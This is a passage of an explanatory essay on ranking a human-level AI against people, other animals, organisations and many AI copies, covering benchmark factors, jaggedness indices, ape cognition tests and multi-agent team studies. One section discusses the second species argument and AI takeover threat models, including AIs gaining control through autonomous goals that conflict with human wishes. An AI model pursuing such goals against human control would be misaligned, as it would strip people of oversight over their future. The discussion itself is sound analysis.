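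Comparing only models of about the same age should remove much of this effect. Krakauer did this with four benchmarks. The first component captured 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% for the next six months and 64% after that. The decline is consistent with the arrival of models trained for long chains of reasoning, which were especially good at mathematics. But the three groups contained only eight, seven and four models, so the decline may just reflect which models he included.

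Epoch AI distinguishes two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, so improving it improves them all. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look about the same in both. Epoch AI takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on programming did not make its models exceptional at mathematics. The difference matters for ranking because, in a contingent world, a high index score is poor evidence about any ability that developers haven't worked on.

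### Why two general factors don't make one scale

Even a strong general factor among people and another among models would not be enough to rank a person against a model. Three imaginary people and three imaginary models take a puzzle test and a science test:

| Test-taker | Puzzles | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Person A | 80 | 20 |
| Person B | 90 | 30 |
| Person C | 95 | 40 |
| Model A | 20 | 70 |
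| Model B | 30 | 80 |
| Model C | 40 | 90 |

Within each group, C scores higher than B on both puzzles and science, and B scores higher than A on both, so each group has a strong general factor. But when any person is compared with any model, each scores higher on one of the two tests. With equal weights, Person C leads Model C by 67.5 to 65, but Model C leads once science gets more than about 52% of the weight. The correlations within each group don't show how many puzzle points a science point is worth.

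Psychologists call the missing condition *measurement invariance*, which means that a test measures the same thing in the same way in both groups. The pseudonymous blogger Cremieux, in *Nonhuman Intelligence*, illustrates how it can fail with two groups who take the same test after one has seen the answers. For that group, the test measures memory. What a test measures can change even when the same people take it twice. Cremieux cites a study in which students' first scores on a medical admissions test correlated with intelligence and predicted their grades three years later. Their retest scores were more closely related to memory and did not predict the grades.

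Cremieux tried to check invariance for an AI by giving 26 pattern puzzles to Claude 3 Opus fifty times. A model with one general factor fitted a human sample's answers very well, but it could not be fitted to Claude's because Claude gave almost the same answers every time. Fifty runs of one model are more like one person taking a test fifty times than like fifty people, so this attempt doesn't show whether invariance holds. A simpler and more informative check compared which puzzles were hard. Different groups of people found the same puzzles hard, but Claude's successes and failures had essentially no relation to theirs. Claude 3 Opus dates from early 2024, and newer models might behave differently.

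Newer evidence also suggests that people and models find different things hard. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) adapts three tests that neuropsychologists use on patients. In one, the test-taker searches boxes for hidden tokens and should avoid reopening a box without reason. Eleven people working from memory scored 0.88 out of 1 on the hard picture version. When they could see a record of their moves, they scored nearly 1 on the test as a whole. Several models scored close to zero on the hard picture version even though they always had that record. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the pictures came with a description in words. The people mainly had trouble remembering, while the models had trouble using information they already had.

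On pattern puzzles, whether people or models scored higher could depend on the format. Nine people solved 43–44% of the puzzles written as text, while GPT-5 solved 54–61%. People average 81% on the picture version, but the models generally did worse on it than they did on text. The human samples are tiny, but Haznitrama and colleagues found that the models were weaker with pictures in all three tests.

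The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab has placed groups of people on a scale like Epoch's. It says that a model rated level with experts on its scale matches their accuracy on particular sets of closed questions, and that models do not exceed experts on every dimension. Such a scale can summarise performance on the chosen benchmarks, but using it to rank people and AI overall also requires evidence that the benchmarks measure the same abilities in both.

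### Measuring jaggedness

Another option is to report how uneven a system's abilities are. The Google DeepMind proposal *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes how to do this.

The judge first expresses each score relative to people by subtracting the human average and dividing by the human standard deviation, a measure of how much people differ. The result is called a z-score. Average human performance has a z-score of 0, and about 84% of people fall below 1. The judge then limits all z-scores to between −3 and 3, so that one vastly superhuman ability doesn't outweigh the rest. The *jaggedness index* is the standard deviation of the system's own z-scores.

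The worked example uses a mathematics contest with 15 questions and Chollet's original grid puzzles:

| Model | Mathematics | Puzzles | Average z-score | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human average | 6.24 correct | 64.2% | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 correct (z = 1.99) | 41% (z = −1.02) | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 correct (z = 2.29) | 75% (z = 0.47) | 1.38 | 0.91 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was above the human average overall, although about 84% of people would have beaten it at the puzzles. Gemini 3 Pro was better at both tasks, and it was less jagged because it improved more at the puzzles, where Gemini 2.5 Pro was weak.

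A system equally bad at everything would have an index of 0, so an index of 0 doesn't mean that a system is good. Real people don't score 0 either, because every individual has strengths and weaknesses, which is why Morris and colleagues use the average of a group. To decide whether an AI is unusually jagged, it is better to compare its index with a typical person's than with 0. A person whose five abilities were unrelated would typically have an index of about 0.8, and one whose abilities correlated at 0.5 would have about 0.6. The AI from the start of this section, with percentiles of 99, 99, 90, 10 and 30, has an index of about 1.5.

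The human baseline also has to be the same for every test. In the worked example, the mathematics baseline comes from entrants to a difficult contest, while the puzzle baseline comes from people much closer to the general public. If ordinary adults had set both, Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably have reached the limit of 3 in mathematics, and its index would have been about 2.0 instead of 1.5.

Morris and colleagues still propose a form of ranking, in which the level of AGI is a *floor*, a general level of ability that a system exceeds in its areas of special strength. This is close to the minimum rule, and it suits questions about whether a system can work without help. They add that a very jagged system could transform parts of society while its floor is still low, so the floor alone would give too little warning.

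### When a ranking may be stated

A judge can state a ranking under these conditions:

1. If one being dominates the other, say so and name the list of abilities. The ranking holds for that list only.
2. If neither dominates, name the rule and the weights, explain why they suit the purpose, and give the weights at which the order would reverse.
3. Call one being more capable "overall" only if it stays ahead under every rule and set of weights that an informed critic might defend.
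4. Treat two beings as tied if the uncertainty in their scores is large enough to change the order.
5. Don't say that one being is "twice as capable" because its score is twice as high.
6. Don't use a general factor found among models to rank a model against people, or the other way round, without evidence that the tests measure the same thing in both.
7. In all other cases, publish the separate scores and leave out the ranking.

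Under these rules, a judge could say that the AI with two weak abilities outperforms the median adult at work that rarely needs them, but not that it is more capable overall. A critic could reasonably defend using the geometric mean or giving those two abilities more weight.

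## Ranking species: people, other animals and AI as a new kind

An AI equal to the median adult would rank below about three billion people in a list of individuals, but below at most one entry, *Homo sapiens*, in a list of species. Second place is therefore much easier to reach among species, provided that humans come first and the AI outranks every other animal.

### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

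Humans clearly rank first by what each species has achieved, since no other species has written a book or built a spacecraft. The evidence is more mixed if we compare what individuals can do before anyone has taught them much.

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children had been talking for about a year but were years away from school. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average and the orangutans six, and all the apes had grown up in close contact with people. Ten tasks dealt with the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward or comparing quantities. The other six were social, such as following someone's gaze. These are some of the percentages of correct responses:

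| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Reaching a reward with a stick | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| Following a reward whose hiding place moves | 57 | 70 | 47 |
| Finding a reward by the noise it makes | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| All social tasks | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Copying a solution after a demonstration | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Working out what someone tried and failed to do | 85 | 59 | 56 |
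| Pointing to a hidden reward | 72 | 74 | 73 |

The researchers wanted to know why people end up so much more capable than apes. If the reason is simply more general intelligence, children should outperform apes by about as much on physical tasks as on social ones, as Tomasello and Moll (2010) later stressed. If people have a special talent for learning from one another, young children should outperform apes mainly on social tasks, because they haven't yet had time to learn much else. The averages fit the second explanation better.

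Children did significantly better on nine tasks and chimpanzees on three, with no clear difference on the remaining four, so neither group dominates the other. The children's lead on social tasks depends on how those tasks are weighted. Copying a demonstrated solution took only three trials but counts for a third of the social average. Without it, the lead would fall from 38 points to 20.

These tests may have favoured the children, because people designed and ran them. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies found no sign that apes do better with a partner of their own species, and that the children were shyer than the apes. They take more seriously the objection that children also did better on three physical tasks that required working out a cause before acting. The human speciality might therefore be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's intentions.

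An ordinary adult would presumably beat both groups at nearly everything in the table, so the study doesn't show that adult humans and adult chimpanzees are equally good at physical tasks. As with AI, the result depends on which people set the human level.

The order among other animals is no clearer. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave 18 macaques and baboons the same tests as apes and were surprised to find largely comparable results. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* makes a similar comparison for birds. Dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks and better on social ones, according to Herrmann and colleagues. These species may be close in ability, or the tests may be too coarse to separate them. Either way, the results give little support to the familiar ranking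 that puts apes just below people and all other animals further down.

### Ayumu's memory

In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa reported a memory test on which a young chimpanzee named Ayumu beat adult humans. Five numerals appeared briefly on a touch screen before white squares covered them, and the player had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they hid. A random guess would be right one time in 120. When the numerals stayed visible for 650 milliseconds, Ayumu and a group of university students were right about 80% of the time, according to Science News' *Chimp Champ*. At 210 milliseconds, Ayumu was right about 79% of the time, and none of the nine people tested came close.

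But Ayumu had practised for many sessions and the people hadn't practised at all. Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, found that two people matched him after practising. Collins (2024), in *Humans 1, Chimps 0*, adds that Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson then trained two students to do better than Ayumu. Collins was correcting his own 2012 post, "Chimps 1, Humans 0", which had repeated the original claim.

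In *Primate Memory*, Matsuzawa still thinks Ayumu is exceptional. He says that people improve with practice but that none has matched Ayumu's speed and accuracy on a version with nine numerals, in which the rest disappear as soon as the player touches the lowest. People usually need ten to twenty seconds to memorise the positions before they start. He reports that two other young chimpanzees also beat the students on the five-numeral test, while Ayumu's mother, Ai, did about as well as students trying it for the first time.

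Even if Matsuzawa is right about nine numerals, that would not show that chimpanzees have better working memory than humans in general. Read, Manrique and Walker (2022), in *On the working memory of humans and great apes*, reviewed many kinds of experiment and concluded that chimpanzees can hold two items in mind, give or take one, roughly the same as a child of four or five. Adult humans can hold about seven. Collins notes that they also question whether Ayumu's task measures working memory at all.

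The dispute matters for ranking people and chimpanzees, but hardly for ranking an AI. Any cheap computer can store the positions of nine numerals.

### What people learn from one another

Much of what sets people apart from other animals is knowledge accumulated over many generations. *Homo sapiens* is at least 200,000 years old, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago and writing about 5,000 years ago. People's powers have grown enormously since then, far too quickly for changes in the brain to be the main cause.

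Commenting on the post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a reader with a physics degree says he has no idea how to make bronze or stone tools. He recommends the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*, which describes European explorers who died in places where hunter-gatherers lived well, and isolated societies that lost the ability to build complex boats after their populations became too small. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025) attributes humanity's achievements to such shared knowledge, and above all to written language, which let that knowledge spread around the world.

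Chimpanzees have some culture. Matsuzawa studied a community at Bossou in Guinea that cracks oil-palm nuts between two stones. Chimpanzees at Gombe in Tanzania have the same nuts and plenty of stones, but nobody has seen them do it. Young chimpanzees at Bossou take four or five years to learn the technique by watching adults, who tolerate them but don't actively teach. This slow learning is consistent with the apes' poor scores for copying a demonstrated solution.

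If this account is right, a person who grew up alone would rank much lower. Herrmann and colleagues expect that a child raised outside any culture "would develop few distinctively human cognitive skills". The few known cases of children who grew up without human company are poor evidence, because severe neglect harms a child in many ways. A fair comparison would be with a chimpanzee raised in similar isolation. People in groups can also quickly make up for missing culture. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had no shared sign language created one among themselves.

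Solving new problems unaided is a different ability from learning what others already know. Humans are far ahead of other animals at learning from others. Researchers have raised chimpanzees almost like human children, and none learned to use language as a child does. The evidence that humans are also the best at solving problems without any help from culture is weaker. Some people therefore suspect that another species might be more inventive, and point out that African elephants have more neurons than people. Neuron counts are weak evidence, since a larger body may need more neurons. But the absence of elephant technology doesn't prove that elephants are less inventive, because a clever species that couldn't pass on its inventions would leave little trace of them.

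A judge can still rank humans first in most kinds of thinking despite this uncertainty. Learning from others is a very useful ability, and there is no good reason to exclude it. The cultural account explains why people come first, but it also shows that the top rank belongs to a person with an education and a society, rather than to a human brain by itself.

### An AI trained on the human record

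A language model gets much of this accumulated knowledge from the human writing in its training data, much as an engineer learns calculus from teachers and books. People who discount the model's abilities as borrowed should also discount what humans learned from others. They would then be comparing an unschooled person with an untrained network, which can do nothing useful.

The model's reliance on the human record does limit what its rank can show. The reader with the physics degree doubts that someone given the code and computers for a modern language model in 1950 could have done much with them, because there was no internet to train on. Reaching human level by absorbing the human record shows that a model can learn what people know, but not that a society of such models could have produced that record from nothing. The best evidence about a model's inventiveness is what it adds to the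 record, and AI has already solved open problems in mathematics.

The human record also covers some abilities much better than others. It contains many explanations of algebra, but people learn to ride a bicycle by practising, not by reading about it, and homing pigeons can't describe how they navigate. An AI trained mostly on text will tend to be strong in the areas that people write about, where other animals are weakest.

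### The second species argument

In the claim that a human-level AI would rank second, people come first. A well-known argument about the dangers of AI reverses that order and puts humanity second. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (x-risk is short for existential risk) sets it out roughly like this:

1. Humans control the natural world, and have driven other species extinct, mainly because of their superior cognitive abilities.
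2. If another "species" with superior abilities appears, people will therefore no longer decide what becomes of the world, and the future will be worth far less.
3. AI will become that species.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell called a similar worry the *gorilla problem* in *Human Compatible* (2019). Gorillas are strong and intelligent, yet their survival now depends on what people decide. Russell asked whether humans could keep their "supremacy and autonomy" in a world with much more intelligent machines. In a 2024 essay, Carlsmith reduced the argument to the premise that AGIs would be like a second advanced species, more powerful than humans, and the conclusion "That's scary." He added that this was very far from airtight logic, though he liked the intuition behind it.

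All these versions are about AI above human level. Russell's machines have "substantially greater intelligence", and Ngo's summary at the end of *AGI safety from first principles* begins with AIs that are much more intelligent than people. The argument therefore doesn't show that an AI equal to a person would outrank humanity. It also doesn't support the claim that such an AI would rank just below people, because comparing humans with something superior to them doesn't show how AI compares with chimpanzees or dolphins.

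The argument also moves from premises about cognitive abilities to a conclusion about who controls the future. AI Impacts objects that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but don't dominate them in any obvious sense.

This objection applies less to Ngo's version. In the introduction to *AGI safety from first principles*, he expects AIs to become better than people at the tasks by which people maintain control, such as coordinating large societies and using advanced technology. Being better at those tasks is much closer to having power than being better at chess is. His argument also depends on the AIs acting autonomously on large-scale goals that conflict with human wishes, because an AI without such goals could be more capable than everyone alive and still have no power over them.

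### Chimpanzees and leopards

*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* objects to reasoning from humans' power over chimpanzees. Chimpanzees are presumably more intelligent than the leopards in their forests, but they don't rule the leopards, which sometimes kill them. The writer, who admits to not being an expert, knows of no general pattern in which the most intelligent animal in a place controls the rest. Humans may be the only example, which would be little evidence for a general pattern.

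A common reply is that intelligence brings great power only above some threshold. Readers of the post suggest several thresholds, including good weapons, stored food and cooperation in large groups, but the most popular is the ability to accumulate knowledge across generations. Humans are above that threshold, while chimpanzees and leopards are both below it, so the difference in intelligence between the two animals matters little.

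The reply explains why chimpanzees don't rule leopards, but it weakens the analogy with AI. If the biggest gap in ability is between species that accumulate knowledge and species that don't, people are already in the first group. An AI that accumulates knowledge better than we do would not surpass us by as much as we surpass chimpanzees unless there is another such gap above us, and nobody knows whether there is.

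One reader answers that a large difference in speed might be enough. Someone who was awake only one day a month would soon be unable to keep up with everyone else. Another reader points, as Gubrud did, to how quickly an AI could be copied. These are serious reasons to think AI could gain a great deal of power without crossing any new threshold. But they depend on speed and numbers, so they don't apply to a single AI that thinks as well as a person, at a person's pace.

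Greater intelligence doesn't guarantee victory even in a direct contest. Another reader gives the example of two drivers heading straight for each other, each hoping the other will swerve. A stupid driver can beat a rational one by visibly committing to going straight, because the rational driver's best response is then to swerve.

### Where a human-level AI outranks other animals

Scoring each species by its typical member doesn't work for AI, since chess engines, chatbots and warehouse robots have little in common. If the best system at each task represents AI, AI already ranks above people at chess. If we score each kind by what its members do together, humanity's score includes what its companies and governments achieve. The simplest comparison is between one human-level system and the typical adult of each species.

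An AI that matches people at a task ranks where people do among animals at that task. It outranks every nonhuman animal only at tasks where people do, unless it has additional strengths. The examples below assume that people work without instruments.

| Task | Some of the best animals | Would an AI that only matched people outrank them? |
|---|---|---|
| Language, mathematics and science | the chimpanzee Ai, who learned symbols for objects, colours and numbers | yes, by far |
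| Making tools | chimpanzees, and New Caledonian crows that make hooks for catching insects | yes, if it can control something like hands |
| Finding the way home | pigeons, from more than 100 km away | no |
| Following a scent | dogs | no |
| Timing a pounce | leopards | no |

Many real systems would do better than this on some rows and worse on others. A drone with satellite navigation can find its way home at least as reliably as a pigeon. A model that only reads and writes can't walk, so it ranks below a beetle on that ability. Pothos and Widdows think the remaining limitations of chatbots are that they have no body and, apparently, no awareness.

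They also give a reason to leave homing and pouncing out of a ranking of individuals by intelligence. Nearly every pigeon can find its way home and nearly every person learns to walk, so we wouldn't call an individual intelligent for doing either. They regard such skills as a kind of intelligence that belongs to the species and comes from its evolution. That seems a good reason to include these skills when ranking species, especially since the claim is about the most *capable* beings, not only the most intelligent.

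We can rank an AI with the full cognitive abilities of an adult human above every nonhuman animal at language, mathematics, science and long-term planning. If we compare only those abilities, an AI slightly less capable than people could reasonably be called second. If we also count movement and the senses, neither people nor such an AI outperforms dogs or pigeons at everything, so the ranking depends on how much weight we give abilities such as smell.

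## Ranking organisations, humanity as a whole and many copies of one AI

An AI with the abilities of one adult can't run a railway or build a jet engine by itself, but companies do both. If companies and states count as beings, such an AI ranks far below second, because a great many of them are more capable.

### Whether a firm or a state counts as a being

The philosopher Christian List (2021) treats corporations, courts and states as agents because they can have goals and act on them. In *What is it like to be a group agent?* (2016), he tentatively argued that such groups are not conscious. Anyone who thinks a being must be conscious can therefore leave companies out of the ranking. But the same test might exclude AI, which then could not be the second most capable being. Since the claim is about capability, having goals and acting on them is the more useful test.

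Humanity as a whole passes that test less easily than a company does, because it has no government that decides for everyone and its members often work against one another. But its achievements include those of every company and state, so anyone who counts it as a being should rank it first. About 200 states and many millions of companies come next, and most of them can do far more in their own line of work than one person can.

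### What groups do better than individuals

The forum post *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity* argues that many organisations are already more intelligent than any human. The post treats an organisation's computers as part of the organisation and judges it only by the skills its goals require, so an oil company's inability to compose music would not count against it.

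Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told the writer that organisations are not superhuman, because none is better than even the median person at everything people do. He added that organisations are made up of people, whose brains must fit inside skulls, while an AI could fill a warehouse. The writer replied that many organisations already have warehouses full of computers.

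Neither standard works well. If only the skills relevant to a being's goals count, a chess engine counts as a superb intelligence. Muehlhauser's standard is close to dominance, and one being rarely dominates another when both have many abilities. An organisation can also hire people with skills it lacks, as an oil company could hire a composer.

However, AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI safety, argues that corporations far outperform individuals only when a task splits into many human-sized parts. A company can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once. But no number of programmers could write an operating system in one minute, and no number of people could play great chess at one second per move. Einstein invented general relativity, which ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to do.

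A simple model shows why adding members to a group helps so little when a problem needs a single deep insight. Suppose each person proposes one idea, the quality of ideas follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, and the group always recognises the best one. On average, the best idea scores about 123 in a group of ten, 149 in a group of a thousand and 173 in a group of a million. Going from a thousand people to a million adds about as much as going from ten to a thousand. Real groups do worse, because people tend to have similar ideas and often fail to recognise the best one.

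Organisations can also be slow. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to a chapter of Bostrom's book, gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a Target shop. An employee can react at once, but that is one person's reaction. The company's own thinking went into the procedures that put an employee there, and it may have taken months or years.

### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

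Bostrom divides superintelligence into three forms. A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind does, but much faster. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing group. A *quality superintelligence* can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, however many of them try. Corporations most resemble the collective form, but AISafety.info notes that Bostrom reserves the term for systems much more powerful than today's organisations.

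Speed is usually more useful than numbers. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person who worked ten times as fast would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one. A fast mind also spends less effort on communication than a group does. One clear advantage of a group is that its members may know different things and approach a problem differently.

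Bostrom also thinks that each form could eventually produce the others. Companies already do this to some extent. Nobody at DeepMind could have beaten Ke Jie at Go, but the company built a program that did. If a judge counts an organisation's computers as part of the organisation, the company deserves the credit; otherwise, the program does.

Parity with humanity as a whole is a separate threshold from human level. According to *Superintelligence 6*, Bostrom places a *crossover* between human level and parity, and "strong superintelligence" after parity. Past the crossover, the AI's own work contributes most to its further improvement. If humanity counts as one being, an AI would rank second only while it was more capable than every person, firm and state but less capable than humanity as a whole, and it would then be far above human level.

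### Why the first human-level AI may be far above human level

Katja Grace argues that AI will meet the strict definition of human-level only when the last skill reaches human level, and that by then it will be far better than people at many others. AI Impacts' *Human-Level AI* (2014) quotes her argument.

Board games show how far ahead of people an AI could be at some skills by the time it matches them at the rest. Chess programs passed the highest human rating in 2006, and a Go program beat the top-ranked player in 2017, so a machine that had to match the best people at both games would have arrived in 2017. If chess programs had kept gaining 43 rating points a year after 2006, that machine would have been about 490 points above Magnus Carlsen's record rating, enough to score about 94% against a player with that rating. With hundreds of skills instead of two, much more time could pass between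 the first skill reaching the level of the best people and the last.

The lead would be smaller if most skills depended on one underlying ability, because the machine would then reach human level at many of them at about the same time. Some skills also leave little room for improvement. For example, nobody can beat a careful player at noughts and crosses. A general system may also be worse at chess than a program that only plays chess. These points reduce the likely lead, but they would remove it only if all the skills reached human level at almost the same time.

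The argument applies whichever people we use as the standard for "human-level". For example, an AI that is at least as good as the median adult at everything, and much better at many things, dominates the median adult.

### A million copies

A developer can also increase what an AI does without making any one copy better. *Superintelligence 5* lists the advantages Bostrom expects digital minds to have. Their components work about ten million times faster than neurons, although the minds would not necessarily think that much faster. Developers can duplicate them as often as they like, and copies may share goals because they come from the same original. Some kinds of AI could also share memories, so one copy could pass on what it learned from a patient or a failed experiment to all the others. Today's language models usually have to share lessons through written notes or wait until their developer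 trains them again.

These advantages multiply. Suppose a developer runs one million copies of an AI that does any desk job as well as a typical worker, but ten times as fast. The copies work all 8,760 hours of the year, while a full-time worker does about 2,000:

1,000,000 × 10 × 8,760 ÷ 2,000 = 43.8 million worker-years per year

That is roughly the labour force of Germany, but only about 1.2% of the world's labour force of around 3.7 billion people. Matching the global labour force would take about 84 million copies.

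| Running copies | Speed compared with a person | Worker-years per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the same | 4.4 |
| 1 | 10 times | 44 |
| 1,000 | 10 times | 43,800 |
| 1 million | 10 times | 43.8 million |
| 84 million | 10 times | about 3.7 billion |

Even one fast copy would do as much work as a firm with 44 employees, if the tasks suited it. The copies' combined labour also matters more when they all do the same kind of work. The world has roughly ten million full-time researchers, so a million copies doing only research would add more than four times as much research labour as people supply now.

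But more labour doesn't produce proportionally more discoveries. A reader of *Superintelligence 5* used four lists of major advances to estimate that advances per scientist fell by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000 from 1800 to 2000. He blames poor organisation, since scientists can't read or even notice most of what others publish. Others reply that earlier scientists made the easy discoveries. One of those replying, who worked on graphene, says each of his experiments had to be much more complicated than the last. AI copies that share what they know might solve the organisational problem, but they couldn't make the discoveries themselves any easier.

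### Teams of AI agents against single agents

The calculation assumes that a million copies do a million times as much work as one. Experiments with much smaller teams show that how much output grows with team size depends heavily on the task.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single AI agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks. They gave both sides the same instructions and tools and tried to equalise the computing they used. The models included GPT-5 and its contemporaries, which are now about a year old. These are some of the success rates for teams in which a lead agent directed the others:

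| Task | Single agent | Team with a lead agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 50.6% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | 27.8% |
| Planning in a crafting game | 56.8% | 28.2% |

Financial analysis can be divided among agents, with one reading the news, another reading company filings and a third looking at operations. But the crafting game has to be played one step at a time. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the stone and crafted the wall. A team split this work among three agents, one each for the recipe, the inventory and the crafting, although only the third was necessary. Agents that worked independently did even worse, with a success rate of 17%.

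Across the six benchmarks and four kinds of team, the average change was −0.3%. Teams tended to do worse than a single agent when that agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. Mistakes multiplied 17-fold among agents that worked independently, but only about fourfold when a lead agent checked their work.

Many other studies make teams look better than they are by allowing them more computing than the single agent. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) reviewed nine studies to correct for this. In one of them, single models answered 67.0% of questions correctly on average, and five agents debating their answers got 71.5% right. Taking the most common of five independent answers gave 74.7%. Across the nine studies, teams scored about four percentage points lower than single models given several attempts or a similar budget.

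Debate is also expensive. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a formula for the number of independent attempts that would cost as much as one debate:

*KT* + (*T* − 1) × *K*(*K* − 1) × *r*

Here *K* is the number of agents, *T* is the number of rounds and *r* is the answer's share of the total length of question and answer. If answers are as long as questions, *r* is 0.5, and two rounds among five agents take as much compute as 20 attempts. Two rounds among 1,000 agents take as much as 501,500 attempts, and the agents use nearly all of that compute to read one another's answers. A million copies couldn't all read one another's answers, so they would need managers and departments, as people do.

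Better organisation helps. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that efficiency doesn't rise steadily as agents join, but that a structured team keeps coordination overhead down. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), pairs of agents given different information about a shared problem fell short of the best that one agent could do alone. A simple change to how they conversed recovered some of the loss, which suggests that the agents could reason well enough but communicated badly. Other failures may be harder to fix. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), teams of language models scored only about 6% overall, whether the tasks were easy or hard.

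Developers nevertheless report major results from much larger teams. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 of its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. That is 880,000 agent-hours, or 440 working years even if each agent was no faster than a person. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that mathematicians outside the company had not yet reviewed the paper at the time. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Says 10,000 AI Agents Solved $1M Maths Problem* (2026) reports an allegation by researchers at New York University and Anthropic that OpenAI had used leaked details of their research, which would mean the agents did not solve the problem unaided.

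Two months later, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) described how 1,000 agents reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A formal proof is close to ideal work for a large team because it splits into many smaller statements, and a computer can check each one before other agents rely on it.

These results suggest that large teams can do extraordinary work, but neither report compares the team with one agent that had the same computing power and more time. The small experiments make that comparison, but with older models that had mostly not been trained to work together. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) pointed out that many teams relied on elaborate instructions, and predicted that developers would train later models to cooperate. The average of −0.3% is therefore a poor guide to what future teams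 will achieve.

### Identical errors

The errors in a million people's estimates partly cancel out because people make many different mistakes, whereas copies of one AI tend to make the same ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested this with rough numerical estimates, of the kind needed to guess how many piano tuners work in a city. The errors of two runs of the same model correlated at 0.91 on average, and those of two different models at 0.59. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people.

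If all errors are equally large and any two correlate at *ρ*, the average of *n* estimates is as accurate as the average of *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. As the group grows, this number approaches 1 ÷ *ρ*:

| Group, however large | Correlation of errors | Equivalent number of independent estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of one small model | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| Different small models | 0.59 | 1.7 |
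| Different large models, forecasting | 0.77 | 1.3 |
| Human forecasters | 0.1 to 0.3 | 3 to 10 |

By this measure, a million copies of a small model are barely better than one. Better models may not solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models have more errors in common, even when they come from different companies.

Thinking alike would also limit the copies' insight. In the earlier model of a group looking for one good idea, the best idea from a million copies would score about 123 if the quality of their ideas correlated at 0.9, no better than the best idea from ten independent people.

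The correlation matters much less when copies do different parts of a job and something reliable checks the results, as with a formal proof. It matters most when one copy checks another's work, because the checker is likely to miss the same mistakes. Developers can reduce the correlation by giving the copies different information.

### Hardware and physical work

Every copy needs chips and electricity, so the number of copies depends on money as well as software. If the AI cost as much as a person for the same amount of work, say $50 for each hour a person would take, a million copies running continuously at ten times human speed would cost about $4.4 trillion a year. At 50 cents, they would cost $44 billion, which a very large company could afford. The first human-level AI might also be slower than a person, as AI Impacts warns, and the calculation would then start from a much lower speed.

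Much of the world's work is physical, such as harvesting rice, and 44 million worker-years of reading and writing can't do it. Even research has to wait for physical processes. *Superintelligence 6* cites the writer Kevin Kelly, who thinks faster thinking would not speed up progress very much because slower processes would soon hold it back. If a drug project consists of 80 weeks of thinking and 20 weeks of growing cells, thinking ten times as fast shortens it from 100 weeks to 28, which makes the project 3.6 times as fast. Even infinitely fast thinking would only make it five times as fast.

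### One copy, one model or everything a developer runs

Anyone ranking an AI against people and organisations must first decide whether "the AI" means one running copy, all copies of one model, or everything a developer runs.

One running copy of an AI is most naturally compared with one person. If it only matches a typical adult, about half of all adults are more capable than it is, and so are most organisations.

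If all of a model's copies count as one being, its rank depends on how many are running. A popular chatbot would be less capable at night, when fewer people use it. List's idea of a group agent suggests a better rule. A thousand agents working on one proof have a common goal and divide the work, so a judge can treat them as one being. Copies that answer a million unrelated questions share a design but no goal, so adding up their abilities makes no more sense than counting all the world's accountants as one being.

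The judge should compare everything a developer runs with other companies, including those companies' staff and computers, and avoid counting the same work twice. If OpenAI's agents raise OpenAI's place in the ranking, they can't also appear above it as a separate being.

The same choice has to apply to people, so anyone who compares a million copies of an AI with one person should also compare a million people with one copy of the AI.

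## Writing a forecasting question that can be settled

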